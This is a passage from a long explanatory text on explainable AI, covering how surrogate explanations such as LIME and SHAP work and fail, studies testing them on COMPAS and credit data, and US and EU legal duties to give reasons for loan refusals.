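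Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start and adopting rules that favour such models (see "Published procedures for choosing"). Rudin says readable models need not be less accurate (see "Pneumonia risk and insurance prices from models people can read").

### The defence from science

Scientists learn a great deal from models that they know to be false. The philosopher Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this fact to defend surrogates. He accepts that a surrogate calculates differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, but denies that people therefore learn little from it. His main example is the ideal gas law,

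PV = nRT

which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the law is close to the truth in many conditions, and it tells students that these forces hardly matter there.

Fleisher considers a false assumption a useful idealisation if it makes the model simple enough to grasp, marks a factor as unimportant, or brings out one pattern among many. He concedes that a plain mistake can also simplify a model, so a surrogate must also fit the evidence and predict well, as a scientific model must.

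This condition is hard to meet for a surrogate of a secret model. Chemists know when the gas law fails because they can compress a gas and measure the pressure. The agencies that use COMPAS run the software themselves, but the researchers who fitted surrogates had no access to it, so they could not change the age on a form and see how the score changed. ProPublica also simplified when it grouped ages into three bands. If Rudin and colleagues are right, those bands left out age differences that mattered to the score, and the regression attributed part of their effect to race. Fleisher's argument shows that a surrogate can be false and still instructive, but it doesn't establish whether any particular surrogate is instructive. He acknowledges that current explanation methods often disagree with each other and that successful uses may be rare. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) examines how to tell idealisations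 from deceptive explanations. An owner with a reason to hide bias can deceive people by building a surrogate that shows harmless reasons for the model's outputs.

Even a good idealisation may not be enough for the person affected. Fleisher says that if a lender tells an applicant they were refused because of low income, low income should actually be the reason.

### Comparing the score with what happened

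Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, give a surrogate something to be compared with. They fit two readable models to the same people and the same inputs. The first, the mimic, predicts the secret score, and the second predicts whether the person actually reoffended. Both are sums of separate curves:

prediction = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(prior offences) + h₃(race) + …

The two models have the same form, so the researchers can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the score assigns more risk to people of that age than their record of reoffending supports. There is no equally obvious way to compare two decision trees.

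The simpler models include race even if the original model leaves it out. A lender's model can be biased even without race as an input, because it learns from outcomes that reflect past bias and because other inputs, such as income, correlate with race. In that case, leaving race out mainly makes the bias harder to find.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores they already knew something about. One score for weapon possession adds 3, 1 and 1 points for three facts about a police stop. The mimic recovered exactly those points and gave zero to every other input. For a Chicago police score, the mimic gave weight to the eight inputs the police said they used and none to the eight they said they did not use, including race and sex.

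On COMPAS, the two models matched on prior offences and on ages from 20 to 70, but differed on race. The mimic assigned higher risk to black defendants, and lower risk to white defendants, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned too much risk to women and too little to 18- and 19-year-olds.

However, the mimic model reproduced the score poorly. It was typically off by about 2 points on the scale of 1 to 10, and more complex models did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main cause. Tan and colleagues therefore tested for missing inputs. If a missing input affects both the score and reoffending, the model that predicts the score and the one that predicts reoffending should make errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and almost none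 for the three other scores in the study.

Rudin and colleagues object that the mimic is missing inputs, so its curves may look nothing like the real ones. For example, it puts the youngest defendants at low risk, while the curve Rudin and colleagues reconstructed puts them at the highest. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20.

The result for race is doubtful for the same reason. It also fits poorly with ProPublica's finding that black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants in the same risk category, since exaggerated scores would tend to produce the opposite pattern. The result for women has better support from a comparison that uses no surrogate. Among defendants with a high score, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

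A typical error of 2 points also makes the mimic nearly useless for a case like Rodríguez's. The medium category covers only three scores, so the mimic could not have shown whether one wrong answer on his form had changed his category.

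## Testing surrogate explanations on models whose workings are known

Researchers can test a surrogate directly if they can run the model it explains, which those who studied COMPAS from outside could not do. They can also try an explanation method on a model they already understand, treating the model as opaque and comparing the explanation with how it actually works. Researchers have tested LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation tools, in this way.

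### How LIME explains one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a local surrogate around a single input, such as a film review that a model rates as 80% likely to be positive. LIME is designed to work on any model that returns an output for a given input.

1. **Perturb.** LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the review by deleting words at random.
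2. **Query.** It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. **Weight.** Copies that resemble the original review get a high weight, and copies with many deletions get a low one.
4. **Fit.** LIME picks a small number of words, such as ten, and fits the weighted sum of them that best matches the recorded outputs.

The explanation is the list of words with their weights, for example +0.3 for "superb" and −0.1 for "slow". For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

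In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy, and z′ lists which words the copy still contains. L is the squared disagreement between surrogate and model, with nearby copies counting most. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it zero for surrogates with up to K words and infinite for longer ones. The weight is

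π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original input and the width σ sets how local the explanation is. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of only 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. A model that labels every sepia photograph "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so no list of patches can explain it. If a model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no weighted sum will match it well.

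### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a loan model gives these average scores, depending on which facts about an applicant it is given.

| What the model knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 |
| High income | 0.5 |
| Steady job | 0.3 |
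| High income and steady job | 0.8 |

Income adds 0.3 if the model learns it first and 0.5 if the model already knows about the job. SHAP averages the two and credits income with 0.4. The job adds 0.1 or 0.3, so it gets 0.2. The credits, or attributions, always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one:

f(x) = average of f + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

where φⱼ is the attribution of feature j. This property is called completeness. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so software usually approximates the result. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, one common version, kernel SHAP, solves a weighted fitting problem very close to LIME's.

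The two kinds of explanation still have different uses. LIME's weighted sum is a predictive surrogate, so it can be run on another nearby input and its output checked against the model's. SHAP's attributions divide up one output and don't predict others. In the example, income has an attribution of 0.4, but the score would drop by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, if the high income were withheld from the model. SHAP's definition guarantees that the attributions add up correctly, so a correct total isn't evidence of a good explanation.

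### A close fit that misses the target

Suppose we want to explain the model f(x) = x² at the input x = 1, the target. The surrogate is a straight line fitted to equally weighted points spread evenly from 1 − h to 1 + h.

Writing t for x − 1 gives x² = 1 + 2t + t². A line can copy 1 + 2t exactly. The remaining t² is symmetrical around the target, so the best a line can do is replace it with its average, h²/3. The fitted line is therefore

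g(x) = 1 + h²/3 + 2(x − 1)

Its slope of 2 is exactly the slope of x² at the target, but its height there is wrong by h²/3. The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the average squared disagreement divided by the variance of the model's outputs. The disagreement is 4h⁴/45 and the variance is 4h²/3 + 4h⁴/45, so

R² = 1 / (1 + h²/15)

| h | Surrogate's output at x = 1 (the model's is 1) | R² |
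|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.003 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.79 |

At h = 1 the fit looks excellent, but the surrogate is a third too high at the input it is supposed to explain. The model's output ranges from 0 to 4 over this neighbourhood, so an error of 0.33 in the middle hardly affects R².

The slope was right only because the sample was centred on the target. If the points run from 0 to 4 instead, the slope is 4, twice the true value, but R² is still 0.94 and the output at x = 1 is still 1.33, so neither number would reveal the mistake. This mistake could happen in practice because LIME's version for tabular data samples from the whole range of each feature and relies on the weights to make the explanation local.

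### Measuring the error near the target

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found the same pattern in a neural network that sorted points on a plane into two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. Burger chose 50 target points where the network's output was between 0.49 and 0.51, fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random points around each, and tested it on 4,500 new ones. The surrogates were logistic regressions, the kind of model ProPublica fitted to COMPAS.

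| Distance from target | Share of test points | Average squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

Skill, as with hurricane forecasts, measures improvement over a baseline, and 1 is perfect. The baseline here is a surrogate that gives the same output everywhere. Near the targets, the disagreement was about twice the overall figure, and the surrogates were only modestly better than the baseline. At the exact targets they were off by 0.19 on average, so where the network's output was 0.5, a typical surrogate's was about 0.3 or 0.7. The overall disagreement was lower because nearly four fifths of the test points were far from the targets.

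Burger tested the hardest places, where the network switches from one class to the other, so surrogates may do better elsewhere. But the people who want an explanation are often near a cut-off. The random points also had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, which is wide compared with the inner radius of 0.3. A narrower sample would probably have reduced the error at the target, just as a smaller h reduces the error for x².

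### Perturbations that could not exist

A surrogate also learns from the model's output on made-up inputs, some of which may be impossible. Burger tested this with five features from American census records: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Adding Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to real records broke a physical rule in 72.9% of cases. Noise that preserved the correlations between features broke one in 73.2% of cases.

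Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has neither, random noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of copies. The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but the surrogate must still fit it. TREPAN's invented loan applications had a similar weakness. Drawing copies from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible people.

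The 73% figure is for simple noise, not LIME. In a separate test with LIME's own sampler, only 0.2% of the samples broke a physical rule. That test left out capital gains and losses, so it doesn't show that LIME would have avoided the problem. A detector for unusual records flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples, compared with 10.1% of real records it had not seen.

Testing how a model handles unusual inputs requires unusual samples. Burger did not find that impossible samples make a surrogate inaccurate, but a surrogate that fits such samples well may describe a population that doesn't exist.

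### Surrogates that can bend

Researchers have tried to improve local surrogates by sampling closer to the target and by replacing the straight line with a more flexible model. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) did both by drawing samples directly from a ball around the target and fitting a spline, a chain of straight segments whose slope can change where they join. In tests on five data sets and three kinds of model, with neighbourhoods of several widths, their method's typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average.

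Much of the gain seems to come from the sampling. An earlier method, LEMON, also samples from a ball but keeps a straight-line surrogate, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Shrestha and colleagues drew their test points from the same kind of ball, which favours methods trained on such samples.

They also averaged the error over the neighbourhood and did not report it at the target, where it can be much larger than a high R² would lead readers to expect. In the x² example with h = 1, a surrogate made of two segments that meet at x = 1 has an R² of 0.996, but its output at the target is 0.83 instead of 1. That error is half the straight line's.

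A more flexible surrogate is not always better. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) used as the surrogate a decision tree whose questions have gradual instead of yes-or-no answers. They explained a neural network on eight data sets and measured fit by R² and stability by how similar the explanations were across repeated runs. A stability of 1 means the explanations always gave the features the same relative weights.

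| Data set | R², straight line | R², neural tree | Stability, straight line | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The tree fitted much better on the California data but worse than a straight line on the Ames data. On the digits it was less stable and still explained little more than half of the variation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some difference between explanations raises the chance of finding the most faithful one. This helps only if the user can recognise the most faithful explanation, which again requires checking it against the model. Gradual answers also make the tree harder to read, because every branch contributes to the output.

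### What LIME recovers from a linear model

If LIME can't explain a simple model, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) therefore calculates what LIME produces for a linear model, which is a weighted sum of features. The paper studies the version of LIME for tables of data, which first divides each feature into ranges, usually four with equal numbers of people. The surrogate then uses only whether each feature falls in the same range as the target's.

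The results are partly reassuring. With enough samples, each feature's coefficient is proportional to its true weight, and features that the model ignores get zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tried a model with ten available features that used only two of them:

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 to these two features and roughly zero to the other eight. It identified the right features and signs, but made one look almost three times as important as the other, although their true weights are the same size. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width of the neighbourhood from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ became zero.

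The division into ranges explains how this can happen. Suppose a score equals income in thousands, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and divided into four equal ranges, and the neighbourhood is so wide that all samples count equally. A feature's coefficient is then the average output inside the target's range minus the average output outside it. For an applicant who earns 90, the average is 87.5 inside the range and 37.5 outside it, so the coefficient is +50. For an applicant who earns 40, the averages are 37.5 and 54.2, so the coefficient is −16.7. This negative coefficient correctly shows that the applicant's income range lowers the score compared with the other ranges, but earning less would not raise the score, because more income always helps in this model. With three equal ranges, an applicant in the middle one would get a coefficient of zero.

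In their second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg extended the analysis to LIME's default settings. Features the model does not use still get a weight of zero, apart from random noise. Two people whose features all fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, but the explanation can change completely when one feature moves into the next range. For decision trees, LIME can produce misleading artefacts. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that LIME gives sensible explanations of linear models and simple trees for text. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found the same for linear models and elementary shape detectors for images.

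These results describe what LIME produces after very many samples. *GLIME* (2023) proves that the coefficients settle within a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. LIME may need far fewer in practice, since the proof doesn't show that so many are necessary.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

SHAP gives correct results for linear models too, but readers can easily misunderstand them. Suppose a score is 10 points for each year in the current job plus one point for each thousand of income. An applicant has been in the job for the average time and earns 30,000 more than average. SHAP attributes 30 points to income and none to the job, because the applicant differs from the average only in income. Another year in the job would still add 10 points, so the zero doesn't mean that time in the job doesn't matter.

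With a linear model, a reader who knows the averages can work back to the true weights. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, proved that this is impossible for flexible models. Suppose a user looks at an attribution and decides whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Let a be the chance of deciding correctly when the output would rise, and b the chance when it would fall, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

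a + b ≤ 1

Flipping a coin gives a = b = 0.5, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a guess. The theorem has four conditions.

- The method is complete, as SHAP is, and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, also has both properties.
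- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the data that define the average include values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a wide range of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The user relies on the attribution alone.

A model with a single feature, such as income, illustrates the idea behind the proof. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the model's output for an applicant minus its average output. Suppose two models both give an applicant 0.6 and both average 0.4. The attribution is 0.2 for both, even though one model's score rises with income around this applicant and the other's falls. A flexible model can always keep its average at 0.4 by adjusting its scores at incomes far from the applicant's.

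The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might work better on the networks that people actually train. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They found the true answers by changing one feature at a time, up and down, by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, and simple slopes did much better on some tabular data sets. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

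SHAP correctly divides up the gap between a prediction and the average, but problems arise when people use the result to predict what changing a feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing that directly by changing the feature and running the model again. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough random queries will detect any effect above a chosen size with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. They estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect from small changes to ten pixels.

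*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving the whole group one attribution. In the earlier loan example, income and job would share an attribution of 0.6, so there is no need to split the part that depends on having both.

### Explanations that disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022), cited by Dembinsky and colleagues, reported that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Some of these conflicts are harmless because both explanations are correct but measure different things. For the applicant with an average time in the job, SHAP would rank income first, while a method based on slopes would rank time in the job first, because each year adds 10 points and each thousand of income adds one.

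Burger's experiments show a more troubling kind of disagreement, in which the method stays the same and only the samples change. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with surrogates fitted to similar real records. Drawing a new sample from the same records changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the features, which breaks the links between them, changed it in 20%. All these surrogates matched the forest about equally well on new records, so fidelity can't be used to choose between their rankings. With LIME's own sampler, the most important feature differed in 90% of cases and the average squared disagreement was more than twice as large. LIME's samples differed from the others in several ways, so Burger doesn't attribute the difference to any single cause.

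Anyone who can choose between methods or settings can pick the explanation that suits them, which is a concern when lenders use such tools to give reasons (see "Loan refusals that must come with reasons"). Readers can't tell which explanation is accurate by how sensible it looks because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, an odd explanation may come from a faulty method or from a faulty model that the method has described correctly.

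### Tests with a planted answer

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they could read, so they knew in advance which words a correct explanation should include. They trained two kinds of model to judge book and DVD reviews, limiting each to at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the words the models had used. A simpler method that deleted one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the tree's output unchanged.

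The score counts the correct words LIME found but ignores any wrong ones it added. LIME could list ten words, so if a model had used six, LIME could have listed all six and up to four wrong ones without lowering its score. The test also didn't check whether LIME's weights were right, and Garreau and von Luxburg found problems with those.

Ribeiro and colleagues also planted a flaw in a classifier and tested whether people could find it. They trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME's.

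| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The clinicians in Jabbour's study also saw heatmaps that pointed to a planted flaw, but the heatmaps hardly helped them. The students had an easier task because they knew about misleading correlations and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier worked, while the clinicians were diagnosing patients. The students also saw the same pictures twice, with no comparison group, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations.

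A third test compared two classifiers that labeled online posts as Christian or atheist. One was 94.0% accurate on the usual test posts but relied partly on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers. The other, trained with many such words removed, scored 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier after seeing explanations. Choosing by accuracy on the usual test posts would have favored the wrong one, because those posts had the same misleading headers.

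### Checks for a surrogate

Most users of a surrogate don't know the true answer, but if they can query the model, they can still make four checks.

1. **Fidelity at the target and in the region of use.** Compare the surrogate with the model at the exact input, and then on new inputs from the region where someone will rely on the explanation. For a refused applicant, that might be the incomes they could reach within a year. Burger argues that no single threshold suits every purpose. An error of 0.05 hardly matters for a score of 0.90, but it could reverse the decision for a score of 0.48 when the cut-off is 0.50.

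2. **Realistic perturbations.** Count the samples that break known rules, such as negative ages or working weeks of more than 168 hours. Count unusual combinations separately, because they may be rare without being impossible. Sampling from similar real records avoids impossible inputs, but it can't reveal how the model treats changes that nobody in the data has made.

3. **Stability when refitted.** Fit the surrogate again with new samples and a slightly different width, and see whether the main features and their signs stay the same. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, refitted several kinds of readable model 50 times per setting on ten data sets. Linear models were the most consistent in which features they used, and decision trees were the least. They fitted these models to data and not to an opaque model's outputs, but people use the same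 kinds as surrogates. Stability alone proves little. On the California house prices, the straight-line surrogate had a stability of 0.999 and an R² of only 0.297.

4. **Agreement after interventions.** Change one feature in both the surrogate and the model, and compare how much their outputs move. When x rises from 1 to 1.5, x² rises by 1.25. The line fitted from 0 to 2 predicts a rise of 1, and the line fitted from 0 to 4 predicts a rise of 2. Both lines have the same R² and the same output at the target, so only this check reveals that one is much worse. Repeat it with combinations of features, since a surrogate may be right about each one separately and wrong about the two together.

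None of these checks establishes that the surrogate works by the same steps as the model. Establishing that requires making changes inside the model (see "A readable copy of part of a language model").

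## Loan refusals that must come with reasons

Credit law in the United States and the European Union gives applicants who are refused a loan the right to an explanation of the decision in their own case. A lender can't meet this requirement just by saying that its model predicts well.

### The American duty to give principal reasons

Two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit. Lenders must also give reasons when an applicant's credit report leads them to offer worse terms. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) explains that these rules are meant to prevent discrimination, help people correct errors in their credit reports and teach them about managing their finances.

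The notice normally gives no more than four reasons, even if the model has hundreds of inputs. Lenders usually translate those inputs into stock phrases such as "Length of employment". They don't have to reveal their decision rule, or even say whether a value was too high or too low.

Which reasons count as "principal" depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Official guidance allows a comparison with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. Suppose a simple scorecard has a pass mark of 75.

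| Points for | Refused applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 45 |
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 77 | 90 |

On this scorecard, the applicant lost the most points on payment history compared with people who just passed, but on income compared with all applicants. The lender may give either as the reason for refusal, so a readable model would not remove all the ambiguity.

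In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB 2022). According to Blattner and colleagues, the bureau's circular added that lenders must "validate the accuracy" of their method for finding reasons, especially if the method approximates the model, as a surrogate does. Under a second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), lenders may not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

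Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first to 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second among the documents withdrawn with it. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. The statutes still require lenders to give principal reasons, since the circulars only interpreted that duty. But lenders no longer have the bureau's official guidance on how to check a surrogate.

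### A surrogate that agrees 95% of the time

Suppose a lender uses an opaque network to decide on loans and takes its reasons for refusals from a decision tree that imitates the network. The network refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. The tree matches all 900 approvals but only 50 of the refusals.

| | Tree approves | Tree refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Network refuses | 50 | 50 | 100 |

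The two models agree on 950 of 1,000 cases, or 95%. But the lender must give reasons only to the 100 people it refused, and the tree would have approved 50 of them, so it can't provide reasons for those refusals. Even a tree that approved everyone would agree with the network 90% of the time, though it couldn't explain any of the refusals.

In general,

overall agreement = (1 − r) × a + r × b

where r is the share of applicants the network refuses, a is the tree's agreement on approvals and b is its agreement on refusals. When r is 10%, b can fall from 100% to 50% and cost only five points of overall agreement. Even a tree with 99% overall agreement could fail on one refusal in ten. A lender should therefore measure b separately. Even a high b would not show that the tree refuses people for the network's reasons.

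### Testing explanation tools on credit records

LIME and SHAP, the tools tested in the previous section, explain each refusal separately, so researchers can test them on refused applicants alone. Blattner and colleagues did this in a joint study by Stanford researchers and the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab. They used credit bureau records of just over 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The models predicted whether a person would default on any credit card or go bankrupt within two years of opening the new account.

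The researchers built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features. A larger neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, used all 652. The area under the curve was 0.82 for the logistic regression and 0.87 for XGBoost. They counted anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused, and drew a random sample of 3,000 people who were refused based on XGBoost's predictions.

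Five companies that sell explanation tools then named the four features that contributed most to each refusal, and Blattner and colleagues did the same with four open-source tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers devised two indirect tests.

1. **Similar applicants.** They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something outside the four features must have mattered.
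2. **Changed features.** They moved the four features in the applicant's favour, within the range found in the data, and ran the model again. If the features were important, the predicted risk should fall more than it does after similar changes to four random features.

The table shows average results for four SHAP tools and all three LIME tools. "Complex models" means XGBoost and the larger network.

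| Features chosen by | Similar applicants accepted, complex models | Accepted after changes, complex models | Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression | Accepted after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Chance | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools did far better than chance, while LIME did little better than chance. LIME probably did well on the logistic regression because it fits a weighted sum, and logistic regression is itself close to a weighted sum.

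The other two SHAP tools, which the table leaves out, ranked features by the absolute size of their effect. With these tools, the complex models accepted 15% to 24% of similar applicants. Absolute size is a poor guide to reasons for refusal because a feature that strongly helped the applicant can rank first. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features the same way, so some of LIME's weakness may come from the ranking rather than from LIME itself.

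The test of similar applicants can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely correlates with it. The test of changed features is better at this. Blattner and colleagues also changed the features most closely correlated with the ones the tools named, and in the complex models this always had less effect than changing the features named by the four better SHAP tools. But the effects were small. Changing all four named features lowered the predicted risk of default by about four percentage points on average.

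SHAP looks better in these results than in those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who tested it on a harder task and found it close to guessing. The task was to predict whether a small change to a single feature would raise or lower the output. A tool can pick out four features that matter without reliably predicting the direction of such an effect.

The tools often listed different features for the same person and model. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Grouping features under 14 broader descriptions, such as "credit utilization", raised the averages to 2.3 and 1.5, partly because two lists are more likely to match when there are fewer categories. An applicant could therefore receive different reasons depending on which product the lender had bought.

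The study is dated, since its records end in 2017, and its models were much less refined than a working lender's. The credit bureau hid the names of some features, so nobody could test the stock phrases that applicants read. Burger also found unstable rankings in 2026 experiments, but on census records instead of credit files.

### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions made about them. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an outside agency's credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

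National courts had taken a narrow view of what companies must disclose. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the weight a model gives each factor across all cases. A refused applicant might then learn that income generally makes up half of the score, even though their credit history decided their case.

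The Court of Justice required more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

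A new directive on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when the decision is based solely on such processing. A consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. They can also state their own view and ask for a review. Górski notes that the directive doesn't define "logic", so the explanation could be anything from a note that the lender used AI to a set of formulas. Although the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling interprets the GDPR, it suggests that neither would be enough.

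Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also grants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include credit-scoring systems. Under the Act as adopted, this article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change Article 86's start date, but the article's effect may depend on when the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

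The date hardly matters for most consumer loans. Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the right, and Górski concludes that the directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. The words "to the extent" may mean that Article 86 still covers loans outside the directive, such as mortgages.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Górski argues that even an accurate account of the model would not give applicants what these laws entitle them to. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the ruling, but nobody expects an account of which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that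 relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

Górski sees lists of feature weights as tools for developers. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, lawyers found such explanations unfamiliar and were unsure what to make of them. A lender that sends consumers these lists formally complies with the law but gives them nothing they can act on. Górski therefore reads the right to explanation broadly, as a right to a justification that consumers can understand and challenge.

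The argument is convincing about how to present a justification, but a persuasive justification can still give the wrong reason for the decision. Suppose the network refused an applicant because of an old debt, and a loan officer who sees only the refusal writes that the applicant's income was too low. The letter may be clear and consistent with the bank's policy, but the applicant will spend their appeal arguing about income. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications. He acknowledges that they can state falsehoods, which he hopes to limit with rules written by experts.

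A lender might argue that low income was reason enough for a refusal, regardless of how the network reached it. If every refusal can be justified this way, the bank has a readable rule that could make these decisions without the network. Otherwise, the letter has to describe what the network did. *Dun & Bradstreet* also requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so any justification must be based on an accurate technical explanation.

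### "With this income you would have been approved"

A counterfactual statement may seem to satisfy both demands. It tells the applicant what difference in their data would have changed the decision, which is close to what the Court suggested a national court might accept. It is short and needs no mathematics. It also avoids the main weakness of a surrogate, because the lender can test it on the real model. If the lender changes the applicant's income, for example, and the model then approves the loan, the statement is exactly true of the model.

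The trouble is that many such statements can be true at once. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 40 on this formula:

score = income in thousands + 5 × years in job − 10 × missed payments

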